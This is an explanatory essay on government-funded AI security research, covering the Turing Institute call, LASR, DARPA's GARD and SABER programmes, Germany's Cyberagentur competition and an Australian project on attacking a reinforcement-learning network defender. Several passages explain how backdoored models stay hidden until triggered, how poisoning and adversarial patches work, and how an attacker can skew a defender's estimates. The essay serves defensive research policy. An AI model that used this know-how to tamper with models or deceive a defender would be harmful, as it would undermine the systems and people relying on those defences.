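The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024) is a call for research proposals with a detailed set of questions about securing AI. The institute ran it as part of a longer programme with UK government agencies. It covered the security of models, data and training methods, as well as cyber security more widely and the evaluation of advanced models. The table gives five of its questions, with suggestions for a first study of each:

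| Question | Difficulty | What a first study could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Can an owner detect tampering from a model's behaviour alone? | A backdoored model behaves normally until it meets the trigger | The share of tampered models detected with a fixed number of queries |
| Are compressed models easier or harder to attack? | Earlier experiments disagree | The smallest change that fools each model before and after compression |
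| Can activations help an owner notice an attack? | Earlier work for the programme used only inputs and outputs | Attacks caught with and without the activations, at the same false alarm rate |
| Can a buyer confirm which data a developer used for training? | Similar documents can have similar effects on a model | How often a test distinguishes the claimed dataset from a similar one |
| Can developers build safeguards into the training method itself? | Much current work adds safeguards after training | How well the safeguards survive further training by somebody else |

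Compression matters because phones and industrial sensors often cannot run a full-sized model. One common method, quantisation, stores numbers less precisely. If it also rounds the numbers passed between layers, it can mask gradients and distort the results of a study that uses only PGD. This could be one reason the experiments disagree.

The institute also wanted researchers to measure how much a defence reduces accuracy, fairness and ease of explanation, and how much computing time and engineering work it adds. Earlier research for the programme had found the academic literature "ad hoc and patchy at best" in reporting these drawbacks. Without such measurements, an evaluator who knows that a defence halves the attack success rate still cannot advise an office on whether to adopt it.

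Each project could receive between £50,000 and £200,000, excluding VAT, for three to six months of work. Applications closed on 2 September 2024 and projects had to finish by 31 March 2025. The institute wanted a theorist to lead each project and valued analytical solutions over experimental results. It also encouraged researchers to report dead ends, which academics tend not to publish.

### Turning one question into a study

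The first question in the call is whether someone can test a model's structure for security problems without intruding on private data. The structure is the arrangement of the model's layers and the operations they perform, before training sets the parameters. If certain designs are reliably less secure, an assessor could spot them from a technical description.

The researcher first has to decide what the assessor may see:

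| What the assessor receives | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A description of the structure | The kinds of answer the model gives and how many there are |
| The structure and the parameters | Parts of the training data, if an attack can reconstruct them |
| The structure, parameters and training data | All the private records |

Only the first option clearly avoids private data. Even then, a developer might have tried many structures and kept the one that worked best on private records, so the choice would depend slightly on those records. If the developer chose the structure before looking at the data, the description contains no information about whether any particular person's record is in the data.

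A theorist could start with how much a network can increase the distance between two inputs. If each of ten layers can at most double the distance, the network can increase it by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a tiny change to an image might have a very large effect on the output. In an ordinary network, the factor for each layer depends on the parameters, which the assessor cannot see.

Some designs avoid this problem by making each layer rescale its own parameters so that it never increases the distance, whatever the training data. An assessor can confirm this from the model's structure alone. If an input changes by a distance r, each of the model's scores can change by at most r, and the gap between two scores by at most 2r. A decision whose winning score leads by m therefore cannot change as long as r is below m/2. Finding m still requires running the model.

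Most networks have no such built-in limit, so the researcher also needs an experiment. One possible design uses a public set of images and four choices about structure:

1. Choose two options for each of the following: the width of the layers, the function applied after each layer, whether the network normalises its internal numbers, and whether some connections skip a layer. This gives 2⁴, or 16, structures.
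2. Train each structure five times from different random starting points, using the same images and settings. This gives 80 networks.
3. Run several attacks on every network and record the smallest change that fools it on each test image. Take the median for each network, and check for masked gradients.
4. Use 12 of the structures to develop a score that predicts the median from the structure alone.
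5. Write down the predicted order of the other four structures before looking at their results.

Robust accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255 would be a poor measure here because all 16 undefended structures would score about 0%. The size of the smallest successful change can still show differences between them.

The repeated training runs show how much any structure score could achieve. Suppose the median smallest change varies between structures with a standard deviation of 0.3/255, and between runs of the same structure with one of 0.2/255. The share of the variation that comes from structure is

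0.3² / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.69

No score based only on structure could explain more than 69% of the variation among these networks, since five networks with the same structure must all get the same score. If that maximum were close to zero, the researcher could stop and report a negative result.

The last four structures provide 20 networks but only four independent tests of the score. A useless score would put four structures in the right order by luck one time in 24, so even a perfect order would be modest evidence. A better second study would use structures that other people had designed.

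The project seems feasible within the institute's limits. Carlini's team reported that its small image classifiers took six minutes each to train, and at that rate all 80 networks would take eight hours on similar equipment. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps would raise that to about 88 hours. The attacks would need more time, but probably not months.

Even a good result would leave the structure test unable to detect a backdoor that comes from the training data. If the benefits office trained two copies of the same network, one on clean documents and one on poisoned documents, the test would give both the same score. It could help an assessor decide which of many models to attack first, but it could not replace the attacks.

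If the score failed, the NCSC could also use that result in its guidance. It could advise assessors to ask for the parameters and advise owners on how to protect any private data the parameters might reveal.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) brings such questions to universities and companies. The UK launched it in 2024 at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference as a public-private partnership. Its stated aims are to strengthen national security and defence and to support commercial advantage.

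The University of Oxford contributes researchers from five departments and its Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, who work on AI security, supply chain risks and how well prepared countries are. Queen's University Belfast's Centre for Secure Information Technologies also takes part, and companies and academics develop and demonstrate security products there. The Alan Turing Institute does research for LASR's national security objectives and arranges more at other universities in the UK and closely allied countries. Plexal, a London innovation company, handles relations with start-ups and larger firms.

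LASR organises its research opportunities into three areas. Supply chain security concerns hidden risks in pre-trained models and other components that developers build on, such as the benefits office's downloaded language model. Agent security covers the misuse of increasingly capable systems and attacks on them. Infrastructure security covers the computers, networks and access controls that AI depends on, so it includes protecting the office's file of parameters.

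LASR issues a separate call for each area. It posted the calls on agents and infrastructure on 21 January 2026, with deadlines of 1 and 2 March. The supply chain call opened on 14 March and closed on 16 July. Applicants left out of one round have to watch for the next, or send LASR a short description of the system, dataset or scenario they are studying and where people use it, so that staff can judge whether it fits the research programme.

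LASR also works with universities on doctoral programmes, in which students can spend years on questions that do not fit into a six-month project. LASR had no doctoral places on offer in March 2026.

LASR's commercial aim may help results reach users, since a company can turn a research prototype into a supported product. It may also favour research that produces something to sell, such as a new detector, over findings that are very useful but have little commercial value, such as that an office should remove a permission from its agent.

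### What the NCSC and AISI each do

The NCSC's research questions come partly from gaps in the advice it gives to organisations. AISI starts from the most advanced models and tests what they can do and how well their safeguards work. The NCSC would therefore be mainly responsible for a question about how the benefits office should log its agent's actions, while AISI would test whether a new model has become better at hacking.

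The two also answer to different parts of government. The NCSC is still part of GCHQ, while AISI was part of the science department, DSIT. On 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced a reorganisation under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Cabinet Office took over AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. According to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, the government abolished DSIT and merged its responsibilities into a new business and science department.

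This split affects research on AI infrastructure. DSIT had brought together technology policy, AISI and the work on the Code of Practice, which are now divided among several departments. Protecting a data centre that trains advanced models requires the NCSC's knowledge of networks and AISI's knowledge of models. The departments also have to agree on who pays. One technology executive warned ITPro that any such restructuring causes "administrative friction".

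NCSC and AISI staff already work together on some subjects. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces their joint post about using advanced AI to strengthen systems and improve threat detection.

In October 2026, the Cabinet Office added another shared task: working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents. It expects a major incident to develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. AISI has direct experience of the problem from its own tests in July. That experience is useful, but it is also a reason for another body to investigate any future incident at AISI.

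Neither body can make companies act on its research. The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* reports that the NCSC does not make policy and is increasingly frustrated by delays to cyber security laws. The NCSC's findings have to reach companies through guidance and standards, as they did with the European standard for AI.

### Can an intelligence agency be trusted with the agenda?

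GCHQ both gathers intelligence and protects UK systems, and those jobs can conflict. Suppose a researcher finds a way to recover private training data from a widely used type of model. The NCSC would want the models' owners to know, but intelligence officers might prefer to keep the method secret if a hostile government used the same type of model.

The Turing Institute's call shows that secrecy can influence the choice of research. The institute did not prioritise technical work on cyber threats from AI in the first year, partly because such work "could be sensitive". It gave that reason openly, and caution about publishing new attack methods is reasonable. The call is not evidence that anyone has hidden a weakness in AI systems.

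Publishing the questions offers some protection, because once the NCSC or the Turing Institute has publicly asked how to detect tampered models, a university in another country can work on the answer without asking GCHQ. The Turing Institute also allowed researchers to charge the cost of open-access publication to their grants. But a published list doesn't show which questions the agency left out.

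The UK also has a process for deciding whether to tell a supplier about a vulnerability or keep it for intelligence work. This suits a conventional flaw that one supplier can repair. Weaknesses in ML models are often harder to handle because they affect many suppliers at once and may have no complete repair. For example, the method that Ahmed's team used to extract books still worked on some systems 90 days after the companies heard about it. The lack of a repair is a weak reason for keeping a weakness from a model's owners, because they need to know about it to decide whether to keep private data out of the model. Officials could still argue that disclosing an unfixable weakness mainly helps attackers.

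The contract between funder and researcher would settle part of the dispute. Before signing, a researcher should find out whether the funder can delay or block publication, for how long, and who hears an appeal. The Turing Institute required applicants to accept its standard agreement and sent them the terms on request. A funder could also publish a yearly count of the projects it funded, the results it released and the results it withheld.

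Another objection is that agencies influence academics even when nothing is secret. RISCS, one of the institutes the NCSC helped to fund, says on its *Problem Page* that pressure on funding makes it "ever more essential" for researchers to show that their work fits national challenges. A researcher who needs a grant has an obvious reason to choose a problem listed there.

The terms of a funding call also affect what people study. The Turing Institute expected projects to have a defence or national security context and to finish by the end of March. Applicants could propose an extension of up to a year, but the Institute did not guarantee funding for it. A five-year study of whether clerks in a public service gradually stopped checking the agent's drafts would have been hard to fit into this call.

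People who bear the risks of a system may have different research priorities from the agency. For example, a former partner whose address is in a benefits file might want research on who can veto the use of her data, which is not an obvious defence problem. The Turing Institute's agenda did go beyond military needs, with questions on fairness, unequal access to security and the people around AI systems.

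There is also a good case for some steering. Apruzzese's group reviewed research papers and found that academics who choose their own problems have often studied attackers unlike those that companies face. The NCSC deals with real incidents and knows which questions its guidance cannot answer. In the sociotechnical book, it lets researchers choose the method, which limits its influence over the results.

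The best protection is to have other funders. A non-profit organisation funded Rubinstein's attack tool, and research councils can pay for work that no agency requested. The objection becomes much stronger if those sources shrink or start requiring projects to match the agency's list. Outsiders can see the influence of funding in the calls for proposals, but the risk of hidden weaknesses is harder for them to judge.

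## Research programmes in other countries and what they produced

Other governments also fund research on attacks against machine learning, in different ways. The United States has hired one set of teams to build defences and another to test them. Germany runs a competition that eliminates teams as it progresses, and Australia's defence department set up a joint project with universities. For people who evaluate systems today, the value of such a programme depends mainly on whether it produced a method, tool or dataset they now use.

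### GARD and its separate testers

In February 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA issued *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, a call for proposals for a programme of the same name. The call describes a field that was growing pessimistic because most defences worked only against particular attacks and better attacks soon got past them. DARPA wanted defences against whole categories of attack.

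The programme planned 48 months of work in three phases. The first covered a single sensor such as a camera, the second several sensors, and the third combinations such as sound and video. Each team that built practical defences had to protect models for still images and for sound, video or both. It covered evasion and poisoning but not data theft.

To keep the tests objective, DARPA did not let organisations that built defences also work on the testbed. Published defences had often failed because their developers' own tests were too weak, and this separation addressed that problem. A government evaluator designed the scenarios, and at least one per phase had to take place in the physical world.

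DARPA also limited GARD's evaluations by allowing only published attacks. The testbed team could adapt these to new scenarios, but many defences can be broken only by an attack designed for them. A good score in GARD might therefore have meant that nobody had yet published an attack that would break the defence.

### What the targets required

DARPA scored defences with two ratios built from four measurements:

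- N is the model's accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- P is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, such as adversarial training.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The share of lost accuracy that the new defence recovers is (M − P) / (N − P), and its improvement over the existing defence is (M − P) / (B − P). The targets rose steeply:

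| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lost accuracy recovered | Over 0.3 | Over 0.7 | Over 0.95 |
| Improvement over the existing defence, images | Over 1.3 | Over 2 | Over 3 |
| Improvement over the existing defence, sound and video | Over 1.3 | Over 10 | Over 100 |

In RobustBench's results, an undefended CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of 94.78% without an attack and 0% under attack, while the best defended model in the download list keeps 73.71% under attack. The share of accuracy recovered is 73.71 / 94.78, or 0.78. That would pass GARD's second phase but not its third, years after the programme was due to finish.

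The two kinds of target can also conflict. If the existing defence recovers half the lost accuracy, even a perfect new defence is only twice as good, so it cannot reach the target of a threefold improvement. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training recovers about half of the lost accuracy. DARPA planned to use larger image collections, where the existing defence may have been weaker. For sound and video, a hundredfold improvement is possible only if the existing defence recovers no more than 1% of the lost accuracy.

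DARPA also wanted the target values to be "in the 90th percentile" of results from random samples of inputs. Taken literally, this means a defence could qualify on its best tenth of samples, even though an attacker would look for the inputs on which it performs worst.

In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, calls the programme's defences state of the art. Neither that article nor DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, gives scores against the targets, so they do not show whether any team met them.

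The funding record is also incomplete. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described that team's four-year share as a multimillion-dollar effort.

### The tools that outlived GARD

There is much better evidence about GARD's tools. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced the public release of four resources from researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google:

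- Armory is a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library of attacks and defences. Its developers started it outside GARD, and the programme extended it.
- APRICOT is a dataset for testing object detectors against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places in view of a camera.
- A self-study course contains defences with known flaws, so that researchers can practise finding them.

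ART has the clearest record of current use. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs a programme called JATIC, which supplies tools for testing AI models. CDAO's slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), list ART and Armory among JATIC's tools. IBM Research then built HEART on top of ART, according to HEART's *DoD Tutorial*. HEART gives military testers a smaller selection of ART's attacks and an application for people who write little code. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* still lists JATIC among the office's programmes.

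ART is also popular with researchers outside the military, so its faults, such as the weak version of APGD that Cinà and colleagues found in it, can affect many users.

Armory's present use is harder to judge. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a copy of the project's statistics, shows 227 downloads in a month and no code changes in a year, but these figures cover only the version that Two Six Technologies reserved for GARD's own researchers. They exclude armory-library, the newer version to which the company directed everyone else.

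The self-study course seems to be the Google course that supplied 24 exercises for AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark that tests whether language models can break defences. If so, evaluators were still using the course in 2025 for a purpose its developers probably did not foresee.

### SABER and tests outside the laboratory

GARD excluded attacks on military systems. DARPA began addressing these in 2025 with a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Researchers had demonstrated most attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA warns that these results may not show how well the attacks would work in real operations.

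Suppose a printed patch fools a drone's object detector in 90% of digital tests, but dust, distance or a bad angle hides it on 70% of flights. The attack would then work on about 27% of flights. A field test could also reveal a simpler attack that the digital test left out, such as shining a bright light at the camera.

For its SABER programme, DARPA asked for tools and techniques for an "operational AI red team" that can assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) lists data poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft as the threats. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the software that runs a model also counts as an attack, so SABER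 tests more of the system than GARD did. SABER covers only discriminative AI (models that classify or detect), so its tools are unlikely to help the benefits office deal with malicious letters.

*Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse et al., 2020), written for a working group of US defence and intelligence organisations, had already identified the need for such tests. It said that researchers had not sufficiently investigated how to evaluate the security of ML models. Nathaniel Bastian, a co-author, later became SABER's programme manager.

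The call and the answers to bidders were written before the work began, so they show what DARPA wanted to buy but not what the work produced. Outsiders may never learn much about the results, because a red team that finds a way to blind a military drone has good reason to keep the details secret. DARPA could still release the general tools.

### Germany's shrinking competition

The Cyberagentur is a German government company, set up in 2020 under the defence and interior ministries to fund risky research on cyber security. In March 2023, Cyberagentur (2023) opened a competition called "Robust and Secure Machine Learning", at the time its largest programme on the security of AI. It was to last five years, with five phases, and cover five research areas:

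- automated checks on data
- verification of models
- integration of models into larger systems
- hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules
- verification of a whole system from end to end

The agency would pay several teams at once, evaluate their results after each phase and drop teams until one remained. That team would then test its work in a realistic environment.

| Phase | Teams | Main work |
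|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Short concepts |
| 2 | 5 | Research on targeted attacks and unforeseen inputs |
| 3 | 3 | Securing the data that AI systems depend on |
| 4 | 3 | Securing the training process against manipulation |
| 5 (planned) | 1 | Tests in a realistic environment |

Staff from the BSI and the German armed forces sat on the jury that assessed the eleven concepts, according to Cyberagentur's *Focus*. Their presence should favour proposals that public bodies could use, but a jury cannot measure how well a defence will work from a concept alone.

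Cyberagentur announced the third phase in *25 million euros for robust and secure machine learning*. The three approaches were meant for critical infrastructure, situation centres and intelligence work with public sources. There were still three places after the next evaluation, and three consortia started phase 4 in January 2026, according to the agency's *AI training under fire* (2026). If the agency keeps to its plan for one finalist, it still has to drop two.

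That last cut could lose useful work because the five research areas produce different things. A tool that checks training data, for example, cannot replace one that verifies a finished model. A jury looking for the most convincing overall approach might reject the team whose small data-checking tool would have helped evaluators most. The agency could avoid losing such work by requiring the teams it drops to publish their tools and test data.

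Cyberagentur describes the competition's final aim as an AI system that works safely "even under the most adverse conditions". At the start of 2026, the competition had no finalist and had not reached its realistic tests, so it is too early to say whether evaluators will use any of its results.

### Australia's network defender

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber-Security* (Abraham, de Vel and Montague, 2018) sets out the plan for a project of the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department. Its partners were Swinburne University, the University of Melbourne and Data61, which is part of the national science agency, CSIRO. The defence department's Next Generation Technologies Fund financed the project, and the Defence Science and Technology Group and Data61 also contributed staff.

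The project concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Here the program defends a computer network. It observes some computers as vulnerable, patched or compromised, and can patch a computer, isolate it or do nothing. It is rewarded for keeping important services running and penalised for shutting other services down. Abraham and colleagues point out that without this penalty, it would learn to shut down everything that is not critical.

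Someone could attack this defender by manipulating its estimate of the probability that the email server is compromised. In an invented example, the defender loses 40 points for isolating the server and 100 for leaving it connected while compromised. It should therefore isolate the server when the probability of a compromise is above 40%. An intruder who makes suspicious traffic look normal can lower the estimate from 60% to 30% and stay connected. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can raise it from 10% to 50% so that the defender disconnects a healthy server.

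The plan had three parts: a demonstration platform, attacks and defences. In an early version of the platform, a controller monitored a simulated network in which two computers belonged to the attacker and one was a critical server. The attack research would start with measures of success, then cover white-box attacks, black-box attacks and attackers who cooperate. For defence, the researchers planned to use game theory and statistical methods that tolerate corrupted data.

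Abraham and colleagues also had evidence that people were already attacking learning systems. The researcher Brandon Dixon found traces of three hacker groups in the logs of VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus scanners. The groups appeared there changing lines of their malware until the scanners no longer detected it. This trial and error required no access to a model's parameters.

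According to the study, the project would produce a working platform, practical knowledge of attacks and more robust learning methods. The study dates from January 2018, before the main work, so it does not show whether the project delivered them or whether anyone uses them now.

### What researchers put on their lists

Researchers also influence what governments fund, through meetings that funders organise. The US National Science Foundation and its German counterpart, the DFG, held an invitation-only workshop in January 2021 and discussed a draft with more researchers in May. The resulting *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document* (McDaniel, Holz and colleagues, 2021) recommends research subjects to both funders.

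Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model has a stated property, is one of their priorities. In 2021 the best methods worked only on small models, and nobody had a good language for stating what a model should do. McDaniel and colleagues suggest designing and training models so they are easier to verify. They also propose checking only the properties the whole system needs. The benefits office, for instance, might not need to verify how its classifier treats photographs of animals if other software rejects such uploads first.

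They consider data collection too haphazard and want standards for choosing and maintaining training data. They call the question of which threat models are realistic one of the most controversial in the field.

The National Science Foundation later asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to hold another meeting. The April 2026 programme, *Securing AI Systems* (National Academies, 2026), includes an opening talk on why research cycles need to be shorter and sessions on threat models, AI agents and evaluation. It lists Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the paper on real attackers, and Apostol Vassilev, who led the NIST catalogue.

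The table compares these two lists with the 2020 paper by Shipp and colleagues:

| Priority | US defence group, 2020 | US-German workshop, 2021 | National Academies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling attackers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting the whole system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting training data | Yes | Yes | No separate session |
| Formal verification | Not a main topic | Yes | One opening talk |
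| Explainability, fairness and privacy | Part of "trustworthy AI" | Two of three main topics | No separate session |
| Agents that use tools | Not a main topic | Not a main topic | Yes |

The first three priorities recur in every list. They may have recurred for six years because the problems are hard, because funders neglected them or because the same community keeps setting the agenda. The National Science Foundation backed both later meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. The 2026 column also comes from a programme printed before the discussion, so it shows which subjects the organisers chose, but not which priorities the participants agreed on.

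Agents are the clearest addition, and none of the national programmes above was originally designed to address them. A five-year competition designed in 2023 can easily miss a change like this, which is an argument for shorter research cycles.

### Hidden tests and open grants

The programmes also differ in who checks the work:

| Programme | Who tests the work | Evidence that evaluators use its results |
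|---|---|---|
| GARD | A separate testing team and a government evaluator | Good for ART, mixed for the other tools |
| SABER | A red team tests systems that others built | Too early to tell |
| Cyberagentur competition | The agency evaluates teams between phases | Too early to tell |
| Australian project | One project develops both attacks and defences | The 2018 plan cannot show it |

An open grant leaves more of this to the researchers. Germany's national coordination centre for cyber security (NKCS) summarises a current EU example in *Verbesserung der Sicherheit, Privatsphäre und Robustheit von KI-Modellen und -Systemen* (2025). The call provides €21.2 million for projects of €3 million to €4 million each, enough for about five to seven. Non-profit bodies can recover all their costs and companies 70%. Applications closed on 15 September 2026, so the projects have not produced results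 yet.

Grants suit questions whose answers nobody knows how to score. With a grant, a researcher can develop a theory, discover a new kind of attack or find that the original question was wrong. Rubinstein's attack tool came from a grant of less than $100,000. But researchers who receive grants usually test their own defences, and published defences have often failed when other people attacked them.

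Competitions with hidden test sets address that weakness. The TrojAI competitions showed that some detectors worked in one round but not in another, which a buyer might otherwise have learned only after relying on such a detector.

Hidden tests have their own drawbacks. Building one can be a lot of work, as in TrojAI, which had to train thousands of models, and teams will concentrate on whatever the test measures. A fixed set of attacks, even a secret one, cannot adapt to a defence, so a competition for defences needs people who design new attacks against each entry.

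The winner's score also tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose five detectors each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a competition scores each on 100 cases. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest score will average about 75%. The organisers should test the winner on new cases before anyone quotes its accuracy, much as NIST kept a second hidden set.

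A funder can use different instruments for different purposes. Grants are better for finding new attacks and theories, while independent testers should try new attacks on any defence that is claimed to work. GARD came close to combining the two by paying many teams for research and a different team for testing, but the ban on new attacks made it less convincing.

Tools also need maintenance after a programme ends. HEART credits the Linux Foundation's AI and data branch with maintaining ART, so the library does not depend on one defence contract. The original Armory was built for GARD's researchers and is no longer updated. A funder that wants evaluators to be using a tool in ten years should arrange its maintenance before making the last payment.
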